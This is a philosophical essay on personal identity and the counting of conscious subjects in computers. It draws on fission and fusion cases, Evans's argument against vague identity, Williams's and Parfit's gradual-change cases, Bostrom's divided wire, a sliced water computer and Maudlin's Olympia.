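A harder problem is what each person should care about. Sider supposes that he divides into Fred and Ed, and that Fred is later tortured while Ed lies in the sun in Hawaii. Lewis wants to say that psychological continuity and identity both matter. But the stage that Fred and Ed share before the division is continuous with Fred's later stages. If that is enough for Fred's future to matter to Ed, then Ed should fear something that will never happen to him. Lewis replies that the shared stage does the thinking for both people, so it can't want one thing for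 Ed and another for Fred. Sider answers that something can matter to a person even if that person can't form desires about it. If he were in a coma and would be tortured after waking, that future would already be bad for him. In *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, Parfit (1976) objects more generally that continuity can link one person to many and comes in degrees, while identity does neither, so the two can't always coincide.

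### The closest continuer

In Robert Nozick's theory, as Noonan describes it, identity itself depends on how the candidates compare. The original person is whichever later candidate continues them most closely, provided it is close enough and no rival is about equally close. If candidates tie, the original no longer exists.

This is the only answer on which the unchanged run clearly has the original subject. If A stays in the starting state and B changes by 10 bits, A has the original subject. If both change by 5 bits, the original subject ends. As an illustration, say a candidate must be closer to the starting state by at least 4 bits to count as the original. Ines then survives as A if A changes by 3 bits and B by 7, but not if A changes by 4 and B by 6. If both have changed by 5, scrambling another 4 bits of B's memory would let her survive as A.

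The theory also faces a difficulty when there is no tie. A candidate that is slightly closer might run for ten seconds and then stop, while its rival runs for fifty years. On the simplest version of the theory, Ines was the one that stopped. Nozick thought it unfair that an "echo" of a person's former self could doom them, and he also described a version that favours longer-lived candidates. On that version, whether Ines is now A or B may depend on which machine fails next year.

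Noonan points out that the usual wording of the "only x and y" principle doesn't exclude such a theory. If A has the original subject, then facts about A's subject are facts about Ines and not about some third individual, so the principle allows them to prevent B's subject from being her. The theory still conflicts with the point of the principle. Noonan illustrates the conflict with a remark that one product of a tied fission could make to the other: you are lucky that my transplant went well, because otherwise you would never have existed. If Green's machine had failed to start, someone would still have seen the red lamp and had every experience that Red has, but she would have been Ines.

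Noonan considers this objection conclusive. That seems too strong if only the correct description of the same experiences changes. But the objection is serious for anyone who also thinks it matters a great deal whether Ines survives.

### Subjects that last only a moment

Sider accepts Lewis's stages but thinks that we are the stages and not the series. A person is a momentary thing that "was a boy" if an earlier stage with the right connection to it was a boy. In the same way, Ines "will be Red" if a later stage connected with her is Red. This relation can hold between one stage and several others, so Sider can accept the first of these sentences while rejecting the second:

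- Ines will be Red, and Ines will be Green.
- Ines will be both Red and Green.

The first sentence means that Ines is connected to a later stage that is Red and to a later stage that is Green. The second would require a single later stage that is both. No contradiction follows, because "will be" does not express identity and, unlike identity, need not be transitive. Also, only one person is in the room before the division. If Red or Green is going to suffer, Ines can fear that suffering as something that will happen to her.

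One might object that this replaces Ines's future with other people's futures. Sider replies that the property of being about to see a red lamp belongs to Ines herself, even though another stage helps explain how she has it. Lewis had defended a similar account of possibility, on which it is true that a politician might have won an election because someone like him wins it in another possible world.

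Counting over time is more awkward. The number of people who have sat in a chair today should not be the number of momentary stages that occupied it. Sider therefore says only that persons are *typically* stages, and admits that counting without reference to a particular time is a problem. His view suits the narrow notion of a conscious subject better than the ordinary notion of a person, because phenomenal unity already defines a subject at a time. But on his view there was no lasting subject even before the split, so none could continue through it.

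The two ten-bit cases show how much the answers differ.

| Answer | Both runs change by 5 bits | Only B changes, by 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| A further fact | At most one has the original, and the evidence is equal | At most one has the original, and the evidence may favour A |
| Non-branching continuity | The original ends | The original ends |
| A shared past | Two people existed all along | Two people existed all along |
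| The closest continuer | The original ends | A has the original |
| Momentary stages | The original will be each of them | The original will be each of them |

### What a gradual count leaves unsettled

A clear advantage of a gradual account is that if no single bit creates the second subject, no single bit in B needs to end the subject in A. The original can gradually stop being a single subject as its two successors become distinct.

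At a distance of 500 bits, however, the two subjects still have equal claims to be Ines. A smooth count gives no reason to pick one over the other, because similarity, like distance, is symmetrical. On the shared-parts account, Red and Green at first have most of their experiences in common, which may make it less urgent to ask which of them is Ines. But as they drift, the overlap shrinks equally for both.

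A defender of gradual divergence could say that it is indeterminate whether Ines is Red or Green. That treats the successors alike and needs no further fact. The number of subjects is unclear only in the middle of the series and is definitely two at the end, but which of the two is Ines remains unclear however far apart they drift. A defender of a threshold can also say that the number definitely becomes two at the thirty-first bit and that from then on it is indeterminate which is the original. So this reply to the symmetry objection depends on whether identity can be vague, not on whether the count changes gradually.

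### Evans's argument against vague identity

*Can There Be Vague Objects?* (Evans 1978) argues in one page that there can't be vague objects. Let *a* be Ines, let *b* be Red, and let ∇ mean "it is indeterminate whether".

1. ∇(*a* = *b*). This is the assumption that Evans sets out to refute.
2. So *b* has a certain property, that of being something of which it is indeterminate whether it is *a*.
3. It is not indeterminate whether *a* = *a*, since everything is definitely identical to itself.
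4. So *a* lacks the property that *b* has.
5. Identical things have all their properties in common, a principle known as Leibniz's Law. So *a* is not *b*.

This conflicts with the assumption that it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*. Evans adds that if "definitely" obeys a sufficiently strong logic, it also follows that *a* is *definitely* not *b*, which contradicts the assumption outright.

The argument also threatens gradual accounts of the number of subjects. Suppose that at 90 bits each run definitely has a subject, but it is indeterminate whether there is one subject or two. Then it is indeterminate whether A's subject is B's subject. If Evans is right, they are not the same, so there are two subjects. The same reasoning applies at every distance where the count was supposed to be indeterminate, so the count is never indeterminate in the way these accounts require. An account that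 gives a definite fractional count, such as 1.4, doesn't face the argument in this form, but it has to explain what identity means for fractions of a subject.

The usual reply is that only reference is vague. Noonan illustrates it with an example from Sydney Shoemaker. A flimsy walkway joins Alpha Hall to Beta Hall. Smith is lecturing in one and Jones in the other, and it is indeterminate whether they are in the same building. The structure itself is clear, but the word "building" could apply to each hall or to the whole complex, and nobody has decided which. Evans's second step therefore fails, because "the building Smith is in" doesn't pick out exactly one thing that could have the strange property.

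On this reply, Ines's name doesn't pick out exactly one lasting thing. One candidate consists of her life followed by Red's, and another of her life followed by Green's. Noonan observes that people who believe in temporal parts can easily accept that such candidates exist, while others may find this hard. These candidates are the overlapping people of Lewis's theory, but here they explain why her name is vague and need not count as two people in the room.

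This treatment seems reasonable for the question of which subject is the original, because every fact about what experiences occur, and when, can be definite while our names for lasting subjects remain unsettled. It is less convincing for the number of subjects at 90 bits. In Shoemaker's example, the halls and the complex all plainly exist, and we can point to each of them. If it is indeterminate whether there is one pain or two, it isn't obvious what the corresponding candidates are, or how a decision about words could leave the amount of pain unchanged.

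Other philosophers reject Evans's argument itself. Noonan, who finds it conclusive, reports the objection that it uses Leibniz's Law in reverse, by inferring from a difference in properties that two things are distinct. Such a reversal can fail where there is vagueness. Moore (2008) lists Richard Heck, Dorothy Edgington, Michael Tye and others among those who think the argument inconclusive. *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects* (2021) argues that because Mount Everest has no precise boundaries, something must be wrong with the argument, and offers a model of vague objects. Everest shows at least that an object can have vague boundaries in the ordinary sense, but Noonan would say that this too is a matter of which precise region we have decided to call "Everest".

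### Survival by degrees

Parfit avoids much of this dispute by focusing on the relations that give us reason to care about the future, rather than on identity. Identity is all-or-nothing, and a thing can be identical only to itself. He argues that the relations that matter can hold between one person and several others, and that most of them come in degrees.

Parfit uses fusion, the reverse of fission, to support the claim that what matters in survival can have degrees. He imagines that two people's bodies grow together while they are unconscious, and that the one person who wakes up seems to remember both lives. If one of them loved Palladio and planned to visit Venice, while the other loved Giotto and planned to visit Padua, the new person can have both tastes and make both journeys. But if one always voted Labour and the other Conservative, the new person may be a floating voter. Each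 of the original people keeps some characteristics and loses others. Parfit thinks this is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive. He notes that many people welcome treatments that change some of their traits, and few would call that death.

Suppose we measure the strength of Ines's connection with a successor by the linear similarity 1 − *d*/500, which is only a rough stand-in for links of memory and character. If both runs change by 5 bits, her connection with each is 0.99. If only B changes, by 10 bits, her connection is 1 with A and 0.98 with B. The two figures don't have to add up to 1, because they aren't shares of a single Ines. Her connection with A is the same whether or not B exists, so the "only x and y" principle holds for what matters even though it fails for identity on Parfit's account. A's connection is slightly stronger when only B changes, but B is still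 strongly connected with Ines, and we don't have to choose between them.

Many people will feel that this leaves out the main question. If Ines learns that Red will be in pain, she may want to know whether *she* will feel it, and "to degree 0.99" doesn't sound like an answer. Parfit admits that he can't disprove the belief that there must always be a yes or no. He suggests that the belief comes partly from our emotions, because our concern for our own future is simple and we imagine that its object must be simple too. That could explain the belief even if the belief were true, so it isn't a reason to reject it. The case for Parfit's view is that every all-or-nothing answer to fission relies on a fact that nobody could detect, makes identity depend on someone else's existence, or revises what we mean by a person.

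Parfit imagines beings who reproduce by dividing, and who are as close to their immediate successors as he is to himself tomorrow. Over many divisions, memories fade and ambitions change, until a distant descendant has no direct psychological connection with the first being, although an unbroken chain of connections still joins them. On his account, the same loss can also happen along a single line, without a split, where there is no second candidate for being the original.

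## One computation altered step by step

Nightly edits turn the simulated violinist into an accountant over thirty years. There are nearly 11,000 edits, and each might be as small as forgetting the name of a street. There is only ever one run, and it produces one stream of experience at any moment, so Duplication and Unification imply the same number of subjects at that moment. Neither view determines whether the accountant is the same subject as the violinist or, if not, when the change took place.

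### Williams's two descriptions of one experiment

In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) imagines a machine that extracts the information in the brains of two people, A and B, and puts each set into the other brain. Afterwards the person with B's body has A's memories and character, and vice versa. Before the experiment, A and B learn that one of the resulting people will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and each has to choose, on selfish grounds, who gets which. If A chooses to give the money to the person with B's body, but the experimenter tortures that person instead, the victim will remember making A's choice and complain that this isn't what he chose. It seems that A and B have exchanged bodies, and that people should care about whoever ends up with their memories and character.

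Williams then describes one side of the exchange differently. Someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that you will first forget this warning, then that you will forget everything else, and then that you will have false memories of another life. None of this is any comfort, since madness followed by torture is a worse prospect than torture alone. Williams sets out the changes as a series, with torture for the person with A's body at the end of each case:

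1. An operation removes all of A's memories.
2. It also changes his character.
3. It gives him false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. His new memories and character fit a real person, B.
5. The surgeon produces them by copying information from B's brain, which leaves B as he was.
6. The surgeon also puts A's memories and character into B.

A clearly has reason to fear the pain in the first case, and Williams can't see why any later step should remove that reason. Whether the false memories match somebody's life seems irrelevant to whether A will be in pain. The last step makes no difference to the person with A's body. Williams uses pain because it depends little on character and belief. If you learn that you will lose your fear of heights before you wake on a mountain, you have less to dread, but no change of character would make torture much less unpleasant.

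Nozick's closest-continuer theory allows the answer that A keeps his own body in the fifth case but moves to B's in the sixth, where there is a better candidate. Williams thinks lawyers could reasonably settle property ownership this way, but that the answer makes no sense as a guide to fear, because the person with A's body is exactly the same in both cases. Even so, he finds both descriptions of the experiment convincing. He only tentatively suggests that A should choose for the person with B's body to suffer, and he calls this choice risky.

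The first five cases alter one individual. If we substitute a computer for the body, Williams's second argument suggests that the violinist should fear any pain the accountant will feel.

### Parfit's three spectra

Williams's steps are fairly large, so a critic might think that one of them ends A's existence. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit replaces them with a range of cases, each hardly different from the next. A surgeon has many switches. Each one replaces a few of Parfit's memories with apparent memories of Napoleon's life, or makes his character slightly more like Napoleon's. If no single switch could end Parfit's existence, he survives even if the surgeon flips them all.

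He then constructs a similar range for the body, and another that changes body and mind together.

| Spectrum | How the cases vary | The far end | What the series seems to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | The surgeon flips more switches | Parfit's brain, with Napoleon's psychology | Survival does not require psychological continuity |
| Physical | Scientists replace more cells with exact duplicates | A new brain and body, with Parfit's psychology | Survival does not require physical continuity |
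| Combined | Scientists replace more cells with different ones | A replica of Greta Garbo at the age of 30 | There is a sharp line, or the question sometimes has no answer |

The first two results suggest that either kind of continuity is enough for survival. But at the far end of the Combined Spectrum, scientists destroy Parfit's brain and body and build a replica of Greta Garbo from new matter. He can't plausibly be said to survive this. So either he stops surviving at an exact point in the range, or in the middle of the range there is no answer to whether he survives.

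Each case in a spectrum is a separate possible operation, not a stage in one process, which affects how the spectrum applies to the violinist. Parfit points out that a ship remains physically continuous through fifty years of piecemeal repairs, even if none of the original wood is left. Similarly, the accountant may be psychologically continuous with the violinist despite remembering nothing of the violinist's life, because each day's simulated person remembers most of the day before. If the engineer made all 11,000 edits in one night, this chain of memories would not exist, even if the program ended in the same state. If survival requires direct connections of memory and character, rather than a chain of them, the Psychological Spectrum resembles the thirty-year case more closely.

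### A line that no evidence could locate

One reason to believe in a sharp line is that a person who expects pain seems to need a definite answer about whether they will feel it. Suppose the violinist learns that the run will simulate agony after fifteen years, when about half the edits are complete. Williams distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty. If you know that one of five people will get hurt, you can fear that it will be you and hope that it won't, because it will turn out one way or the other. If it is undecidable in principle whether the sufferer is you, no outcome will ever settle the question. Imagining the pain from the inside assumes that you will feel it, while ruling this out assumes that you won't. Williams considers whether you could have mixed feelings, as you might about a treasured object that has undergone a puzzling transformation. But that would treat the sufferer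 as something separate from you, which is what is supposed to be undecided.

Williams argues that there must be an answer, but he doesn't defend a hidden line. Parfit finds such a line very hard to believe in for two reasons. Each difference between neighbouring cases is trivial, but one of them would have to be the difference between life and death. There could also never be evidence of where the line is. In the Physical Spectrum, every resulting person would be inclined to believe that he was Parfit. In the Combined Spectrum, there would be a first person who believed otherwise, but we would have no reason to trust that belief.

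Parfit does not think the view is incoherent, and he describes evidence that could have supported it. If brain damage had always either left a person's psychology basically intact or destroyed all continuity with the earlier person, we might have inferred that memory and character depend on something indivisible, such as a soul. In fact, psychological connections can weaken by degrees.

An epistemicist can explain why we can't find the line, but if our use of the words "same person" fixes it, it is hard to see why it should matter. Parfit considers people who would settle the borderline cases by choosing a point. He says it would be irrational to regard the case on one side of that point as just as good as ordinary survival and its neighbour as just as bad as death. A line fixed by linguistic habits seems no more important than a chosen one. The violinist's fear on one night and not the next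 would be justified only if the line reflected a deeper fact, and a complete record of the program and the hardware would contain no sign of one.

### A question with no answer

Parfit thinks that in the middle of the Combined Spectrum, "Will the resulting person be me?" is an empty question. "Yes" and "no" describe the same events in different words, as "heap" and "not a heap" may both describe the same few grains of sand. Someone who knew which cells the scientists would replace, and how the resulting person would think and feel, would know everything there was to know.

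Williams's point about pain is the main objection. The person who wakes up will be fully in agony, and it is hard to make sense of the idea that this person is partly you. Parfit agrees that his view is hard to believe. He replies that the question of whether this person is you must have a yes-or-no answer only if identity is a further fact, beyond physical and psychological continuity. He argues that there could be such a fact only if people were separately existing entities, like souls. We have no good evidence that they are.

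The empty-question view is easier to accept for alteration than for drift. When two runs differ by 90 bits, an indeterminate count can leave it unclear whether there is one pain or two. In the half-edited run there is definitely one pain, and one subject feels it completely. The only thing without an answer is whether that subject also played the violin fifteen years earlier. So someone who thinks it can never be vague whether an experience is occurring can still accept Parfit's view of this case. (Evans's argument against vague identity would still apply, but Parfit thinks other philosophers have answered it.)

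The view is little help to the violinist in deciding what to feel. Fear could weaken as the connections of memory and character weaken, but Williams found no attitude between expecting a pain and not expecting it.

### An unbroken stream of consciousness

In *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, Dainton and Bayne argue that we can defuse Williams's puzzle by separating psychological continuity from phenomenal continuity, which connects experiences within a stream of consciousness. They think personal identity depends on phenomenal continuity. In *The Phenomenal Self*, Dainton says we can easily imagine surviving the most dramatic psychological changes as long as the stream continues. On this view, no number of edits produces a new subject if the stream is unbroken.

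The connections that hold a stream of consciousness together span only a short time. We hear a note together with the one just before it, but only within about a second. Each of these brief stretches overlaps the next, so the chain can last all day even if its first and last experiences have nothing in common. Switching off a computer could break a chain that links separate runs, but the connections within a single stream lie in the run's past, so nobody can remove them.

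Duncan (2019), in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, tries to support the view without relying on intuitions about strange cases. When you think "2 + 2 = 4", you can be certain that you are the one thinking it. The thought takes at least a few milliseconds, so you can be certain that you last that long. The same is true of the next few milliseconds, and since identity is transitive, you last as long as your stream of consciousness continues. If a neuroscientist erased all your personal memories during the thought, you would still exist when it ended.

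Parfit's discussion of memory casts doubt on this certainty. In his example, he thinks "Snow is falling" on Earth, and several minutes later a replica of him wakes on Mars and thinks "So it must be cold". The replica seems to remember having just had the first thought, and wrongly believes that one thinker had both. Duncan can answer that his argument covers only uninterrupted experience, and the replica's experience follows a gap. But the replica would feel just as certain, so the feeling can't show that the stream is unbroken or that a new subject hasn't taken it over.

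A more practical objection is that people sleep. Parfit's version of Williams's case adds a moment of unconsciousness after the surgeon removes the victim's memories, so that not even short-term memory connects the pain before and after it. Most defenders of the stream view say a person survives such gaps because the capacity for consciousness continues. Labukt (2023), in *Some Problems for the Phenomenal Approach to Personal Identity*, argues that this capacity is a weaker basis for survival. It seems natural that you would survive losing all your memories if a taste of chocolate continued throughout, but less so if you were under anaesthetic, and it would be odd if the anaesthetic made the difference. We could conclude that you survive in both cases, or that the continuing taste misled us and you survive in neither. The violinist's edits happen at night, so the example depends on which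 conclusion is right.

The capacity can also fail temporarily. In one of Labukt's cases, a surgeon removing your tonsils accidentally gives you a drug that disables the parts of your brain that produce consciousness, and your brain then repairs the damage. If survival required an intact capacity throughout, a new person would wake up in your bed. Dainton and Bayne avoid this by counting a brain as having the capacity if it would recover without help. But then you would not survive if the surgeon had to give you a second drug to reverse the damage, which seems just as wrong. Dainton has also suggested counting defective capacities that need only minor repairs, and he accepts that this leaves many borderline cases.

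A paused program whose stored state is intact will produce experiences as soon as someone restarts it, so its capacity for experience seems to survive the pause. But if the stored state is damaged, an engineer has to restore some of the bits before the program will run. Restoring one bit is presumably a minor repair, while rebuilding the whole state is not. The sorites argument therefore applies again, this time to amounts of damage, even though changes of memory and character no longer raise it.

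The stream view may also answer a narrower question than the one people ask about their own futures. Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, argues that phenomenal continuity is not enough for someone to survive as the same person. If so, the accountant could be the same subject as the violinist but a different person.

### Gradual change without a rival

Gradual change in a single run doesn't raise the symmetry objection, because there is only one successor and nobody has to decide which of two is the newcomer. The objection requires two successors with equally good claims, such as two copies that have drifted by the same amount. Williams's sixth case has two candidates but doesn't meet this condition, because one has A's body and the other has A's memories and character, so their claims differ in kind.

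A 10-bit limit on sharing a subject leads to the same contradiction for successive states of one run as it did for three separate runs. Measuring every state from one fixed starting point would avoid the contradiction, but then the point at which the subject ends would depend on which starting point we chose. If each edit flips a different bit, the original subject ends at the eleventh edit when we measure from the state before any edits, and at the seventeenth when we measure from the state after six edits.

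The two cases also differ once the changes are large. Parfit compares people with clubs. If two exactly similar clubs exist at the same time, it is a real question whether you and I belong to the same one. If a club stops meeting and a similar one forms later, there may be no further fact about whether it is the same club. Two runs that have drifted 500 bits apart are like the clubs that exist together. One simulated person can be in pain while the other is comfortable, so there are clearly two subjects. The violinist and the accountant never exist at the same time, so we can't compare them in this way, and someone can still hold that there was only ever one subject.

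## Separating one machine into two

If Duplication is true, dividing one computer into two adds a second subject even if their computations never diverge. The remaining question is at what point in the division that subject appears.

### Four steps from one wire to two

Bostrom starts with a single copper wire in a computer that simulates a person together with the virtual world the person lives in. He divides it in four steps:

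1. Signals pass along the wire as the program runs.
2. Someone imagines a plane running lengthwise through the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into the wire where the imaginary plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

The same steps divide every memory register and logic gate. Signal strength does not affect the computation, but Bostrom adjusts the power supply in step 4 so that each new computer gets the same current and voltage as the old one. There is one stream of experience at step 1 and, given Duplication, two after step 4.

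The second stream must begin at step 3, when the sheet is inserted, because imagining a plane at step 2 does nothing to the wire and step 4 only moves apart two conductors that already work independently. Before step 3, no current crossed the plane, although it could have. If something had blocked the upper half of the wire, the signal would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. The sheet removes that possibility, and each half would now respond separately if their inputs ever differed. Bostrom concludes that counterfactual dependencies, which are facts about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise, seem to be part of what individuates minds.

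The 1,000-bit model shows how little happens at step 3. Suppose that before the sheet goes in, the two halves of each register always hold the same bit. The whole machine then has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Afterwards each half can be in any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states whatever the other is doing, so the pair has

2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰⁰

possible states. But both halves go on receiving the same inputs, so the machine only ever visits states in which they match. The sheet adds an enormous number of possibilities and changes nothing that actually occurs.

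### Doubling part of the circuit

Engineers can spread step 3 over many smaller steps. In one version, the insulation is everywhere from the start but leaks, which raises the possibility of fractional amounts of experience. In the other, which Bostrom calls Case 1, the insulation is perfect wherever it exists, and engineers gradually extend it.

The series begins with separately doubled gates, which add no experience. The engineers then double stretches of two gates, then longer ones, until a significant part of the circuit runs in parallel for a significant time. Somewhere in this series, fragments of a second stream of experience begin to appear. When the doubled stretch covers the whole computer, there are two complete streams.

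Bostrom's test for redundant circuits is whether the added segment would have produced experience on its own. He thinks the same test determines when the fragments begin. Suppose the simulated person sees a red lamp and has a headache, and engineers duplicate the circuits for vision for five seconds. If those circuits could have produced an experience of red by themselves, there are two experiences of red during that time but only one headache.

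The number of subjects is harder to determine. If the second experience of red is unified with no other experience, it belongs to a subject who has only that experience. But the outputs of both visual segments merge and feed into the rest of the machine, so there is equal reason to think each experience of red is unified with the headache. Perhaps both are, in which case there may be two subjects who share a headache, or one subject who has the same experience of red twice. Bostrom's criterion is for counting experiences, so it doesn't settle which description is correct.

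The requirement that the added segment be insulated prevents the number of subjects from growing exponentially with the number of doubled gates. Suppose engineers double ten gates. Any selection of one gate from each pair forms a complete circuit with the rest of the machine, and that circuit would run the whole program if the other ten gates vanished. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such selections, so if every circuit capable of running the program alone had its own subject, a computer with ten spare gates would contain 1,024 subjects.

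Case 1 is compatible with both threshold and gradual accounts. The second experience begins at an exact point only if there is an exact smallest circuit that can be conscious. For example, if a segment of 40,000 gates would be conscious on its own but one of 39,999 would not, the second experience begins with the 40,000th gate. Bostrom's criterion therefore replaces the question of how one subject becomes two with the question of how much machinery any experience requires, which is at least as hard to answer.

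### A computer made of water

In 2022 Chris Percy and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson proposed a thought experiment, the Slicing Problem, in which a single switch divides a whole computer and joins it up again. They wanted a machine that anyone could see how to cut, so theirs computes with water. A stream in a pipe stands for 1, and an empty pipe stands for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and drop into a cup that leads to the output pipe, while a lone stream shoots past the cup and drains away. Exchanging the drain and the output gives an XOR gate, which produces a stream only if exactly one of its inputs is on. Together they make a NAND gate:

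NAND(*a*, *b*) = XOR(1, AND(*a*, *b*))

Engineers can build any logical function out of NAND gates. A water computer complex enough to simulate a person would be gigantic and need a lot of error correction. Its gates have the same shape all the way through their depth, so a flat sheet can divide each one into front and back halves that both still work. Pressing a button pushes sheets into every gate and pipe, and pressing it again pulls them out. While the sheets are in, dye poured into the front half doesn't reach the water in the back.

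Percy and Gómez-Emilsson distinguish two readings of what the button does. On the type reading, a conscious subject corresponds to a kind of computation, so there is still one subject after the slicing. On the token reading, a subject corresponds to a particular instance of the computation, so there are two. These readings apply Unification and Duplication, respectively, to the sliced machine.

On the token reading, someone could keep slicing each half again until the channels become too narrow for water to flow. After *k* rounds there are 2^*k* subjects, or 1,024 after ten rounds. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson call this a consciousness-multiplying exploit, because it adds subjects without adding matter. If the number of subjects matters morally, it might be wrong to pull the sheets out, since that would reduce the number, and it might be wrong to push the sheets in if the simulated person is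 in pain.

They don't think the type reading avoids the exploit. Someone could slice the machine and then slightly change one half, and defenders of that reading would have to choose between sharp and gradual accounts of drift. The type reading also has an odd consequence. If three people are suffering in slightly different ways, making their states identical would leave one sufferer instead of three, even if one of them had to suffer more to match the others.

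The exploit probably does not refute the token reading. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson appeal to the intuition that the amount of experience should be related to the amount of physical material. But splitting a thick rope lengthwise produces two thinner ropes without adding any hemp, and people who believe that computation produces experience never expected a thicker machine to have more of it. The ease of the operation remains disturbing. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson themselves note that a general anaesthetic comes close to the reverse case, since it removes a person's consciousness and later lets it return. An easy, reversible procedure can evidently make a very large difference to what experiences there are.

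The exploit is more troubling for reasoning about probability. In the lottery trick from *The Anthropic Trilemma*, a program that wins against odds of a billion to one needs a trillion extra runs to make itself confident of having won. A winner running on a water computer could press the button instead. Thirty rounds of slicing would produce about a billion subjects, making the odds of having won roughly even, and each further round would double those odds.

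According to Percy and Gómez-Emilsson, a physical theory of consciousness that aims to avoid the exploit should have a physical measure of how conscious a system is and a physical explanation of why experience is unified and has a boundary. Ideally, it would also explain what use consciousness was to evolving organisms. They think the most promising candidates identify consciousness with the energy and configuration of a physical field. Each half of a sliced field would have less energy than the whole and therefore less consciousness, so the total need not rise. A complicated field might also have no spare dimension along which to slice it.

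The first of these features would block the exploit, but it has an awkward consequence. Each half of a sliced water computer produces exactly the same outputs as the whole machine did. If less energy means less consciousness, a simulated person whose headache had halved would go on complaining about it in the same words. Only the second feature bears on how many subjects there are, and a field theory would need a precise criterion for where one field ends and another begins.

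### Brains that split like paper

The Ebborians in Yudkowsky's story *Where Physics Meets Experience* (2008) go through a natural version of the same process when they reproduce. Their brains are flat, and charges flow through them in only two dimensions, so when a brain splits through its thickness, each new sheet contains the whole program. The Ebborian stays conscious throughout, and the new sheets slowly thicken until they can split again.

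An Ebborian called Po'mi asks when exactly one consciousness becomes two. Another, De'da, replies that at one instant the charges move as a whole and at the next they move separately. Po'mi objects that for many picoseconds the sheets are close enough for the charges in each to tug on those in the other. During that time they are "not quite causally separated, and not quite the same computation either." Bostrom's copper wire avoids this complication because he can weaken the links between the halves while keeping their states identical.

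De'da also argues that the question is meaningless, because neither an outside experiment nor the Ebborian's own experience could reveal the moment of splitting. A third Ebborian, Yu'el, answers with a case in which the moment seems to matter. Someone anaesthetizes an Ebborian, stopping all brain activity, and flips a coin. On heads, they split the brain before it wakes, and on tails, they leave it whole. An Ebborian who counts each future waking equally should expect heads with probability 2/3, while one who thinks that splitting makes no difference should say 1/2. If heads means a split into 512 parts, the first figure rises to 512/513, about 99.8%, and the second stays the same. So if the anaesthetic wears off when the sheets are partly separated, what an Ebborian ought to expect could depend on whether there are two subjects yet.

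De'da sticks to 1/2 and says that any other answer leads to paradox. Yu'el admits that counting wakings would let someone win lotteries by splitting and rejoining, but sees no way to avoid some such weighting, for much the same reason Bostrom gives in the case of the temperature readings. If every possible experience occurs somewhere, an orderly experience is evidence of an orderly universe only if we can say that chaotic ones are rare.

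Yudkowsky wrote the story partly to answer a comment by Mitchell Porter about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which one world gradually becomes many. Porter argued that the difference between one and more than one is discontinuous, so a theory that doesn't specify when the change happens must be incomplete. The worlds contain observers, and he was certain that an observer's existence is not vague.

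Porter's certainty that he exists isn't enough for his argument, because it doesn't show how many others exist. As Po'mi says, whoever is having an experience is always one person, and it is unclear whether there is another. Porter could reply that the other person would be just as certain of existing, so that person's existence can't be vague. But if it is indeterminate whether a second subject exists, it is also indeterminate whether there is anyone to have that certainty.

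### Possibilities that never arise

The account of the copper wire depends on what would have happened if the two halves had received different inputs. Since they never do, one might object that a possibility that is never realized can't create a subject.

A version of the problem came up in a 1998 exchange on the Extropians email list, whose members discussed future technologies such as copying minds into computers. Hal Finney described a computer with a divider down the middle of every component. The divider could switch between conducting and insulating. Harvey Newstrom agreed that there would be one individual while it conducted and two while it insulated. Finney then added that the electric fields kept every electron from crossing the divider, even when it conducted. Newstrom replied that somebody must then have divided the circuits already.

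Bostrom would disagree, because his wire at step 2 is exactly like Finney's divider in its conducting state. No current crosses, but it could, so there is one machine. Newstrom seems to decide the number by what the electrons do, and Bostrom by what they are able to do. (Newstrom also doubted that the halves would stay identical, since they would have to take turns with the printer and use different network addresses. Bostrom's machine avoids this by simulating the person's surroundings as well.)

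Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) gives the most developed argument for considering only what actually happens. Maudlin assumes that a person's experience during a period depends entirely on physical activity during that period, so two systems with the same physical activity have the same experiences. He then tries to design a machine that runs a conscious program with as little physical activity as possible.

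He begins with an ordinary machine, Klara, whose memory is a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for one value of a bit and an empty one for the other. Suppose Klara has a toothache while she runs a particular program on particular data, and we record everything she does. We can rearrange the troughs in the order in which she visits them. If she visits a trough twice, we use two troughs joined by a pipe. A simple arm can then travel from left to right, filling and emptying the troughs exactly as Klara did. The arm isn't computing anything interesting, since it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained.

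To turn the arm into a computer, Maudlin adds a float to each trough and a copy of Klara for each step, held still by a block of wood in its gears. A chain connects each float to a block. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would move, pull out the block, and set that copy of Klara running from the correct state. The arm would then stop. Maudlin calls the whole device Olympia. It would respond correctly to any data, so it is running the program. But if the data match the recorded run, no float moves and only the arm does any work.

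Someone who thinks that running the right program is enough for consciousness must say that Olympia has a toothache. The same person will presumably deny that the arm alone, without the idle copies, has one, since it performs no serious computation. But the physical activity is the same in both cases. Maudlin then hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy. The metal touches nothing, but it would jam the gears if they ever moved, so it prevents Olympia from running the program. He also lets the chains slowly rust. After a certain run they are too weak to pull out the blocks, so on this view the toothache should disappear, although nothing in the working parts has changed.

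The argument is about whether there is any experience, but it can be adapted to the number of experiences in the copper wire:

1. The same signals flow through the same copper at steps 1, 2 and 3.
2. If experience depends only on activity, the number of experiences is the same at all three steps.
3. Moving the halves apart at step 4 doesn't change the number.
4. According to Duplication, there are two after step 4.
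5. So there were already two at step 1.

We could have placed the imaginary plane anywhere, and we could have used a hundred planes instead of one. By the same reasoning, a computer with thick wires already contains at least as many subjects as the working strips someone could slice it into. Anyone who finds this absurd has to reject either Duplication or the second premise.

### Replies to Maudlin

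One can reject the second premise by arguing that idle parts matter to the computation. In a 1999 exchange with Marchal on another email list, Christopher Maloney wrote that computation depends on the entire physical structure, including parts that are inactive in a particular run, because they affect what the machine would do in other circumstances. Marchal asked how an inactive block could be needed for an experience during a single run. The computationalist has to accept Maloney's claim, but it doesn't make it easier to see how a piece of metal that touches nothing could eliminate a toothache.

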